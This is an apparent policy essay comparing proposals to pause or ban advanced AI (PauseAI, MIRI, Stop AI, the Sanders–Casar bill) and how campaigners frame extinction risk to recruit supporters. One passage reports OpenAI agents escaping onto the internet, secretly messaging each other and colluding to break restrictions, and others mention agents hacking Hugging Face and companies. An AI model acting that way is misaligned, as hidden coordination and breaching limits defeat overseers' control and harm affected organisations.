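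| How to enforce it | An international agency, inspections and chip tracking | A treaty like the one on nuclear weapons | Chip tracking and a new US agency | Monitored data centres, inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". It also has a plan in case a treaty takes too long. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points out that nearly all training chips depend on three companies: Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies TSMC's machines. If any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop too.

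MIRI's limit on operations is a tenth of PauseAI's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over MIRI's limit and under PauseAI's. Neither limit would stop progress on its own. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would produce an AI as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁷ today.

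MIRI wants to restrict AI research, and its draft treaty would let inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. PauseAI relies partly on a rule against training any model likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities, and suggests that governments consider limits on publishing new algorithms. This difference has little to do with p(doom), because anyone who wants a halt to last for decades has to deal with improvements in algorithms, whether they put the risk at 10% or 95%.

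Stop AI would start with a limit of 10²⁵ operations and then lower it to 10¹². An Nvidia H100 chip performs 10¹² operations in about a thousandth of a second, so the lower limit would outlaw practically every neural network, including the narrow tools that Stop AI says it wants to allow. The group compares its limit to the power of IBM's Watson, which it lists at 80 trillion, so it probably confused the total number of operations with a computer's speed. It accepts that phasing out existing systems could cause infrastructure to collapse, but considers that better than extinction.

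### Whether the demands follow from the risk

Stop AI has claimed that AGI is more than 99% likely to cause extinction, and it is the only one of the four groups that wants a permanent ban. In its proposal, the group argues for the ban without using the 99% figure, on the grounds that nobody can ever prove AGI will stay safe. Someone who believed this would have a reason to make a ban permanent even if the risk were only 10%, because the proof would never come.

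MIRI's estimate of the risk is nearly as high as Stop AI's, but it applies to superintelligence built with present methods, so MIRI wants a halt that governments could one day lift. Whether a ban should be permanent therefore depends much more on whether research can reduce the risk than on how high the risk is now.

Stop AI's demands would also make its proposed ban hard to reconsider. The group wants a US federal agency to protect the public from AI, and every member would have to believe that AGI is impossible to control. If someone did find a way to control it, the agency would have no members who had thought it possible.

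Some of the group's other demands have nothing to do with extinction. It wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to let the members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work. PauseAI wants to ban training on copyrighted material, partly to protect copyright and partly to slow AI down.

MIRI argues for nearly the same treaty from two very different levels of risk. The preamble to the draft on the book's website warns that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people". The research paper argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and should be enough to persuade governments. If the paper is right, the case for the treaty as a whole doesn't require near-certain extinction.

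Activists may still need near-certain doom to justify the harshest parts of the draft treaty. It would let countries sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop someone from building superintelligence, after trying sanctions and other measures if there was time. Suppose such an attack was sure to work but had a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. In expectation, it would kill a tenth of all people. If the superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the attack would cause as much expected harm as it prevented. At 95%, it would prevent more than nine times as much harm as it caused. A government that put the risk at 10% could sensibly sign a treaty and still refuse to attack a nuclear-armed state to enforce it.

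The rules for leaving the treaty also suit governments that are nearly certain of doom. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other countries could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to want a realistic way out and to be more likely to break an agreement without one. Governments that strongly believe in the danger would presumably care less about having one. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building a large data centre.

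Elmore wants an indefinite halt, but a moderate risk doesn't by itself justify one. If the risk is 10% and AI would prevent all deaths, any pause longer than about 13 years fails the break-even test. Elmore also holds that developers must show AI is safe before they continue. Nobody knows how long that will take, so this view supports an indefinite halt more directly.

### Pausing now or waiting for a warning

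Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 for a conditional pause. Developers would run standard tests on their models and have to stop improving them once a model reached a set level of danger. They could continue only after showing that the harm wouldn't happen. One possible test was whether an AI could copy itself and keep running without human help. The pause might begin when a model could do 80% of the tasks this requires with 80% reliability.

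Shah thought that waiting to pause would give safety researchers more capable models to study, and that clearer evidence of danger would make governments willing to pause for longer. He also expected companies to resist less because they wouldn't have to stop anything they were already doing. He admitted that an immediate pause is easier to explain and harder to cheat. A conditional pause could also start too late, but he thought a cautious enough trigger would make that very unlikely.

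This policy looks natural for someone with a moderate p(doom), and Shah did strongly disagree that smarter-than-human AI would almost surely kill everyone, but he wrote that his opinions on pausing wouldn't change if he became much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment. He cared about whether a pause would do better than the alternatives. He tentatively thought the best outcome might be a complete and permanent stop, perhaps with one closely monitored government project to build safe AI, but he set this aside as unrealistic.

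The Existential Risk Observatory, in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, proposed a similar treaty, under which countries would pause once AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable.

Elmore called the idea of starting a pause at the perfect time "crazy". She was talking about timed pauses in general and didn't mention Shah, but her objection applies to his proposal too. She compared waiting for the perfect time to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge, when nobody knows where the edge is. In her view, anyone who knew when AI would become dangerous would already have solved much of the problem. She also feared that there might be no warning before a catastrophe. Governments are so slow, she said, that campaigners have to start asking for a pause now.

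Shah doesn't need to know exactly when AI would become dangerous, as long as developers pause well before then. This could work if AI becomes dangerous gradually and the tests can detect it. But Shah would test a model's safety after training, and MIRI thinks that is too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another. Shah's plan therefore works only if the first model to fail a test is still weak enough to contain.

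Elmore is right that governments are slow, but this doesn't show that a halt has to start now. Campaigners could ask Congress today for a law that takes effect when a model fails a test.

Some evidence from 2026 supports each of them. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The delay is a bad sign for any plan that relies on developers to notice danger. But the incident was also the kind of warning that Elmore feared might never come. By early September, Sanders had announced a bill to pause advanced AI and cited the incident as a reason, which fits Shah's prediction that evidence would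 increase the will to pause.

Voluntary promises to pause have done badly. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from 2023, describes four kinds of conditional pause, ranging from voluntary to required by law. Sanders' office complains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all promised to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Anthropic has since dropped its promise. Nobody has yet tried a legally required pause, so these failures don't show that it wouldn't work.

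New forecasts have made the question of timing more pressing. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

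If AI is likely to be able to automate AI research in 2027, waiting to pause would help much less. Safety researchers would gain perhaps a year with more capable models, and governments would have the same year to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of on-and-off talks to agree on START, a treaty that limited their nuclear weapons. Countries would have to sign a conditional treaty almost as urgently as an immediate one, because the trigger could come within months. If the trigger was AI that could automate AI research, development would probably have to stop in 2027 anyway.

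The forecasts estimate when such AI will arrive and don't help decide whether its chance of killing everyone is 10% or 95%. They could also be wrong. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029, so the group's views can change quickly. Stop AI argues that wrongly predicting short timelines is acceptable, since it would be "fine" if five years passed without AGI. That is true of the danger, but it ignores what people would lose by waiting.

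### What would end a pause

Campaigners who want a pause because the risk is too high should be able to say how low it has to get. None of the four proposals gives a number. MIRI comes closest by calling 10% unacceptable, so if research cut the risk from 95% to 10%, MIRI would still have to support the halt. Elmore wouldn't accept 10% either. The near-certainty and moderate-risk cases start from different levels of risk, but both require it to fall to a similarly low level before a pause can end.

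Suppose that level is 1%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, reaching it takes about 22 years from 10% and 43 years from 95%. If research halves the risk each year, it takes a little over three years from 10% and between six and seven from 95%. Near-certainty therefore calls for a pause about twice as long. MIRI wants to be ready for a halt of several decades, and thinks a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

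Earlier treaties give negotiators little guidance on when a treaty should end. Finke looked at several agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a single country can leave. MIRI's draft treaty also sets no conditions for ending it. It would last indefinitely, with a conference every three years to review how it is working.

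MIRI's paper suggests some conditions for ending a halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would need to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project that it could monitor as a whole. MIRI adds that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentration of power first. These concerns are reasonable, but they could prolong a halt long after the risk of extinction had fallen.

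A fixed end date would be much simpler, but Finke points out that developers could spend the pause preparing to race as soon as it ended, and that the pause would end whether or not AI had become safe. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with the council about how much risk to take. Companies would also have a strong incentive to meet the council's conditions without making AI any safer.

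Finke recommends combining the two. The pause would last a fixed time, and a new organisation set up at the start would then decide the conditions for continuing development. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This would let governments sign without first agreeing on p(doom) or on what counts as safe. But they would be leaving the hardest decision to an organisation that doesn't exist yet, and would probably fight over who ran it.

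PauseAI's pause could last forever, despite the word "temporary" in its demand. Its proposal allows that nobody may ever solve alignment, in which case developers could never train the systems it covers. PauseAI and Stop AI would then want much the same policy for superintelligence, but they would disagree about whether anyone should keep looking for a solution.

### The 2025 statement and the Sanders bill

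In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and control it, along with "strong public buy-in". The statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, signed it. MIRI, which puts the chance above 90% unless governments act, presents its own treaty as an example of how such a ban could work in practice.

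The two conditions fit the moderate-risk case especially well. Requiring scientific consensus would put the burden of proof on developers, and requiring public buy-in would address the complaint that nobody consented to the risk. Neither condition depends on the risk being close to 100%. But people could agree on the statement partly because it leaves so much open. It covers superintelligence but doesn't specify how close to it a company may get, so someone who wanted Shah's conditional pause could also have signed it.

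Lawmakers have taken up the idea. In March 2026, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement to support a moratorium on new data centres. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further.

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on any AI system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold as in PauseAI's proposal. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

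This condition is far easier to meet than PauseAI's. The department could hire people and write rules within a few years without anyone learning how to align a superintelligence. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and the department would monitor their systems for dangerous abilities. The bill would begin as an immediate pause and become something closer to what Shah wanted, but with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

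Unlike the ban in the 2025 statement, this one has no built-in end. Its success would depend on recognising superintelligence in time. The bill's definition includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and nobody could safely wait to see whether a system met that definition. MIRI's draft uses a similar definition but treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

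Sanders and Casar would instead ban AI systems that show certain warning signs, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The deception rule could cover many existing AI systems, since MIRI notes that current models sometimes lie to their users. Casar probably intends a narrower reading, because he said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs.

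*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists penalties for violators of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Neither this summary nor the September announcement gives a probability of doom. Sanders argues that AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, and that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. He also worries about disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, which wouldn't cause extinction.

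Employees of AI companies have backed the bill for different reasons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks nobody should gamble on a technology that could turn out "extremely right or extremely wrong". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Cerón Uribe's reason applies even if the risk is only moderate, while Scholz's is closer to MIRI's view.

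Others share the concern but don't call for a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he didn't endorse their ban and said his group wanted "a more measured approach".

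## Whom each case recruits

An illustrator who has lost work to image generators may want AI development to stop without having thought about extinction. Holly Elmore wants such people in the movement, and has said that PauseAI US is open to anyone who wants a halt to the training of frontier models, "for whatever reason they may have". In 2024 the coalition included artists worried about copyright and their jobs, members of the American actors' union who wanted control over digital copies of themselves, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries.

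Elmore's main fear is extinction, and she said most leaders of the PauseAI groups share it. One sceptic, who doubted that AI would cause extinction but worried about misinformation, plagiarism and lost jobs, asked how she planned to appeal to people with those views. She replied that these worries don't compete with hers, because halting more powerful models would help with all of them.

This coalition suits her argument from ignorance, which doesn't depend on any particular disaster. But a campaigner who believes doom is nearly certain could also welcome the illustrator, and one who puts the risk at 10% could talk only about extinction. Which danger to talk about and how likely to call it are separate decisions, and nearly all the evidence about recruitment concerns the first.

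### Putting extinction first

A volunteer who spent about a year at PauseAI thinking about this problem at first held a view close to Elmore's but later gave it up. The volunteer had expected people who joined for any reason to eventually take the danger of extinction seriously, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. Campaigning on other harms seemed the efficient way to grow because more people would listen.

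The organisers of a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", which had 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded to it. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The volunteer decided that even successful outreach would have pointed PauseAI in the wrong direction, and now thinks extinction belongs "front-and-centre" in everything the group does. PauseAI can still protest about current events. When it accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, its protesters used signs, speeches and even a comic sketch to present extinction as a major reason to care.

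One Facebook group is a weak test of whether artists will join. Even PauseAI's proposed ban on training with copyrighted material would leave in use the image generators already trained on artists' work, so the artists in the group may have seen little benefit in joining. Elmore's group did recruit artists, though she gave no numbers.

The worry about direction is harder to answer. da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI to be a "drift-proof" movement focused on catastrophic risk. They borrow the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A broad coalition can gain numbers but lose unity. Suppose a politician gets 1,000 letters asking for a pause, 300 about copyright, 300 about deepfakes and 400 about extinction. She could satisfy most of the writers with a copyright law and a deepfake law that let companies carry on training.

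PauseAI also needs more people. Da Rui and Fournes recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They think that a sudden event can briefly bring in huge numbers of people, and that only an existing movement can make use of it.

In 2025, Nate Soares of MIRI made a different argument for talking about extinction. He thought people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so openly, because listeners tend to dismiss the idea if the speaker seems ashamed of it and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious danger.

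Soares believes the danger is close to certain, but people with other estimates can also follow his advice. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can say so without embarrassment, but would be ignoring his advice if they borrowed MIRI's number because it sounded more urgent. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs would also be ignoring it. Elmore doesn't do this. She tells people what she fears most and then invites them to join for their own reasons.

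PauseAI's guide for spokespeople takes a middle course. It tells them to open with things people have already seen, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service workers, rather than with science fiction, and then to explain that companies are building far more powerful systems. The guide uses the lost jobs as evidence of how capable AI has become, but a listener who has just lost one of those jobs might reasonably think PauseAI was offering to help get it back.

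### The Seismic message test

The best evidence against leading with extinction comes from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

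The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four messages chosen at random, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with new sets, so each person saw each message about three times on average. A message's score rises when people pick it as the best and falls when they pick it as the worst. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst about equally often.

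| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, and strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality and mental health | Respondents tended to pick these as least persuasive |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

Much of the poor result for mental health came from one message, which described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was zero. No single message explains the poor result for existential risk, which came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Even among people aged 18 to 24, it came only fourth out of six.

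Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They think a message as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get attention and then put people off. But they acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

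The test compares extinction with other topics, so it doesn't show whether the near-certainty or the moderate-risk case recruits more people. To find out, researchers would have to show different groups the same warning with a risk of 5%, 20% or 95% and count how many people in each group signed up. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. It would be cheap to run, and campaigners who argue about which number to use would learn more from it than from another poll comparing topics.

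The method also forces people to rank messages, so a respondent who found all four in a set compelling still had to call one the worst. Respondents said what would move them to act, which may differ from what they would actually do.

A message that scores low on average can still be good at recruiting activists. Suppose 95 people in 100 find the extinction message the least compelling, and the other five find it so alarming that they give up their weekends to campaign. It would come last in the test, yet it could bring in more volunteers than a message that everyone found mildly persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that people in AI safety were themselves "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They take this to mean that such people are unusual, which is probably true, but a protest group can grow a great deal by finding more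 of them.

The argument about jobs may recruit fewer people than its score suggests. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. That could be another reason PauseAI's volunteer failed to win over the artists, although people who have joined an 80,000-member protest group presumably already see the threat as political.

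Focus groups held in the summer of 2026 suggest that campaigners can use both kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts as they listened. The most persuasive script began with current concerns such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and only then warned of catastrophe.

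That seems to support Elmore's model, in which people with everyday worries and people who fear extinction can campaign together. But none of the six policies Engagious tested was a pause. They included safety tests by the Department of Energy, a "kill switch" and stricter export controls on chips. Participants supported these whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so the findings are encouraging for a coalition that wants regulation. Conservative men who feared that China would not restrain itself came closest to PauseAI's demand, as most of them supported a binding international agreement.

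### Evidence that warnings of extinction recruit

Elmore told Shapira that she still hears "every day" of people coming to PauseAI because they read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI US promoted the book without help from MIRI and held launch events in about four American cities. So a group whose leader thinks a 5% risk would be enough for a pause has gained members from a book that says extinction is almost certain.

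Elmore hears from readers who joined, not from those who put the book down after ten pages and decided the whole movement was mad. Readers also spend hours with the argument, which is very different from seeing its conclusion on a placard. Her account shows that the near-certainty case recruits some people, but it can't show whether a more cautious book would have recruited more.

A study at Harvard University gives some idea of who finds the book convincing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 event about the book, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered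 their estimates and none raised them.

These subgroups must have been small, and everyone in them had chosen to attend an event about extinction. But the pattern matches Elmore's complaint about LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. She thought its members, many of whom had known his arguments for years, were more excited by critiques of the book than by the book. If the near-certainty case moves newcomers most, that helps a movement that has to recruit mostly newcomers.

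Shorter material can also change minds. Wilson ran a pilot study in which people read a roughly three-minute explainer about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But people often report a change of mind immediately after reading something persuasive, and becoming more concerned is a much smaller step than attending a protest.

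The largest surge in recruitment followed a moderate estimate of the risk. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings from AI researchers of a 10% chance of extinction. Campaigners then repeated the warning at a protest at the prime minister's residence in Downing Street (IBTimes UK, *10% Chance of Extinction*, 2026).

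This is better evidence than the Seismic test in one respect, because these people acted instead of predicting what they would do. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public can't engage with extinction at all. But the hacking stories were in the news at the same time, and the warning came from people inside the industry, so the number itself may have had little effect. A figure of 50% from the same people might have worked just as well.

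Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, told Foot that the 10% figure was "somewhat optimistic" if people don't pause, but that he doesn't expect extinction because he thinks they will realise the danger and stop. He evidently puts the risk without a pause above 10%, though his overall estimate may be quite low. New members who came because of the 10% warning therefore joined a group whose director thinks the risk without a pause is higher than that, which is easier to explain to them than if he thought it was lower.

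### The walkout and the rallies

In the United States, a group called Irreplaceable tried to combine warnings of extinction with almost every other complaint about AI. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), it launched in August 2026, and its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. On 20 October it held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development.

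Irreplaceable's web page for the event, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, begins its list of quotations with an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%. Further down, it reads, "We will not give up our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". The page first listed 18 partners, including the Women's March, National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch. Irreplaceable later added four. A few partners, such as Stop the AI Race, exist to campaign about AI. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list.

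The warning of extinction was less prominent on the day. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where KQED saw signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as likely speech topics at the Boston event. Extinction was not listed separately, though it could come under public safety.

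The walkout had twenty-two partner organisations, but crowds were not large where journalists counted them. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of students at one campus, Purchase College. If 25 to 50 people came to each of the events in 50 cities and campuses, the total would be between 1,250 and 2,500, though events in New York or Los Angeles may have been much bigger. Turnout may also have been lower because the walkout was on a Tuesday and Irreplaceable was only about two months old.

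PauseAI held a rally in London on Saturday 21 November to demand a moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety measures and democratic controls. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at around 1,000. This number is shaky because it comes from a brief mention on a specialist AI news site that doesn't explain who counted. If it is roughly right, the British movement has grown quickly. Miller remembers only two people coming to its first protest in 2023, and PauseAI's previous record in London was 300.

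The warnings were very effective at getting people to sign up, but so far they have been much less effective at getting them to attend a rally. "Tens of thousands" of new supporters in September means at least 20,000, so even if all 1,000 people at the rally had signed up that month, no more than one in 20 of the new supporters came. Signing up online takes a minute, and many of them probably live far from London.

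Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug led a "March Against The Machines" through the same city. Pull The Plug's appeal for marchers, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as grievances. It doesn't mention human extinction, and its demands are for regulation and democratic oversight instead of a pause. Mills reports that hundreds marched, some with placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

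On these figures, a rally by a group focused on catastrophic risk drew at least as many people as a march about everyday harms, even though Extinction Rebellion is much better known. The Seismic test would suggest the opposite. Two rough headcounts can't outweigh a survey of 1,063 people, particularly since weather, publicity and the route could all have affected turnout. But the London events in late 2026 do show that campaigns about jobs or copyright aren't the only ones that can draw a crowd.

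### Whether the other members would stay

Suppose Congress offered artists payment for the work AI companies train on, and actors the right to stop anyone from copying their faces and voices, on condition that the companies could keep building more powerful models. Elmore would presumably refuse, but many of the artists and actors in her coalition might sensibly accept, since the deal would give them what they joined for. Politicians could then cite it as proof that they had met the movement's demands.

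| Reason for joining | What could satisfy it without a pause | What a pause alone would do |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A law making companies pay for training material | Leave existing models in use |
| Digital copies of actors | A law requiring the person's consent | Leave existing tools in use |
| Data centres | Local limits on building, water and power | Probably slow new construction |
| Future job losses | Generous compensation, perhaps | Prevent losses that only more capable AI would cause |
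| Extinction | Strong evidence that superintelligence would be safe | Reduce the danger while it lasts |

Elmore is right that the members' concerns don't conflict, but some concerns have much less to do with a pause than others. Models can already imitate an illustrator's style or an actor's voice, and a halt to training would not remove that ability. Someone who fears losing her job to a system that developers have yet to build has a more lasting reason to support a pause. She would also be harder to buy off, unless she trusted the government to support her for the rest of her life.

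The artists might stay for reasons other than the ones they joined for. PauseAI's volunteer stopped hoping that they would come to worry about extinction, but mostly because so few joined. At the Harvard event, most newcomers raised their estimates after one session. An artist who campaigned for a year beside people who fear extinction could well come to share their concern, although she would have started with much less interest in the subject than the people who chose to attend that talk.

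Trippenbach and colleagues are more hopeful about a mixed movement. They point out that separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually merged into a lasting environmental movement. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help with catastrophic risks. They admit that such campaigns could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. Even the stronger measures would be only a partial success for anyone who wants a pause, because companies could pass the tests, pay for the audits and keep training models.

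PauseAI US could find out which members stay by asking people why they joined and checking a year later who was still active. Until someone does that, Elmore has better reason to count on people who fear for their future jobs than on those who joined over copyright. Jobs were also the most persuasive theme in the Seismic test. She would still have to convince people worried about their jobs that the threat is a political problem, since many of them think the answer is to retrain.

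## Which case outsiders find credible

In 2024, Stop AI announced that AGI was more than 99% likely to cause human extinction. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, responded that he strongly wished the group would not tie itself to that claim. He wrote that even its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they broadly agreed with Stop AI but didn't think extinction was certain.

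An outsider who hears this will probably remember the disagreement better than the demand. The press release also included AI experts' estimates of the risk, 14 to 30%, so anyone who trusted those experts had a reason to doubt a figure more than three times as high. The colleague who chose the numbers told Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, that the surveys understated the risk because AI researchers don't want to believe their profession will end the world. Ellen answered that researchers could just as well be overstating it, because their field had been promising powerful AI since 1956.

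### Crankery and calibration

Thomas Kwa made a harsher complaint about Ellen's own argument that an AGI's failures would build up until they killed everyone. He saw classic signs of crankery in it, including invented scientific jargon, talk of a proof without any formal mathematics, and appeals to famous theorems. He also cited Paul Christiano, who had read some of the work behind the argument and thought the entire scientific community would probably consider it crankery, even though he himself worries about losing control of superintelligence.

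Ellen denied ever claiming to have a mathematical proof. She said the theorems were comparisons to help readers who already knew them, and that the researcher who devised the argument had used his own formal notation. She asked Kwa to name a false premise or a step that didn't follow, and said that judging work by its style or by who dismisses it is unreliable.

That is a fair standard for a debate between people with plenty of time. But Kwa had read about 50 pages of articles and looked through a 134-page version of a book on metaphysics, and he couldn't make sense of it. He accepted that this didn't show the work was worthless, but thought that anyone claiming a scientific result should explain it clearly. A member of Congress will read far less than Kwa did, and will have to judge a claim of 99% mostly by who makes it and how they sound.

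Another critic, writing about PauseAI, said people with a p(doom) above 90% were "at the very least, uncalibrated", and thought the same of people who were certain that AI would go brilliantly. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so the critic can't show that 90% is wrong, but he can reasonably ask for very strong evidence. Going from 90% to 99% raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, which takes evidence that favours doom by a factor of 11. Going from 10% down to 1% takes equally strong evidence against doom.

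Another participant doubted that most supporters of a pause put the risk above 90%. The founders of PauseAI and PauseAI US don't, at least in their estimates of overall risk. The charge therefore applies mainly to Stop AI and MIRI, and MIRI's number is easier to defend because it applies only if governments don't respond.

### Relying on experts

PauseAI's policy is to defer to experts. It quotes surveys and lists well-known researchers' estimates of the risk from AI, so its volunteers don't have to defend a number of their own. They can tell passers-by that the people who study AI are worried, and passers-by can check that claim for themselves.

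Someone who trusts experts about the risk may also trust them about what to do, and many experts who give moderate figures don't support a pause. Dario Amodei, for example, put the risk at 25% and still runs Anthropic. Experts also disagree about how soon to worry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

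When an expert says a 10% risk is worth accepting, PauseAI can answer with the argument about consent. That argument is weaker against an expert who says a pause wouldn't reduce the risk, because whether it would is partly a technical question.

One critic thought PauseAI was copying the climate movement without that movement's scientific consensus, and compared this to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. Greg Colbourn thought a closer match was the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate. Holly Elmore said that acting as if the issue matters is a big part of how such a consensus comes about. She may be right, but a movement can't rely on a consensus that it is still trying to create.

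Some campaigners avoid numbers. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, tells people in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, his listeners usually want to hear more. But listeners can be interested without agreeing. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, still leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he has made a paid video with ControlAI and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

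### The warnings of September 2026

A moderate estimate reached its largest audience when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, confirmed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

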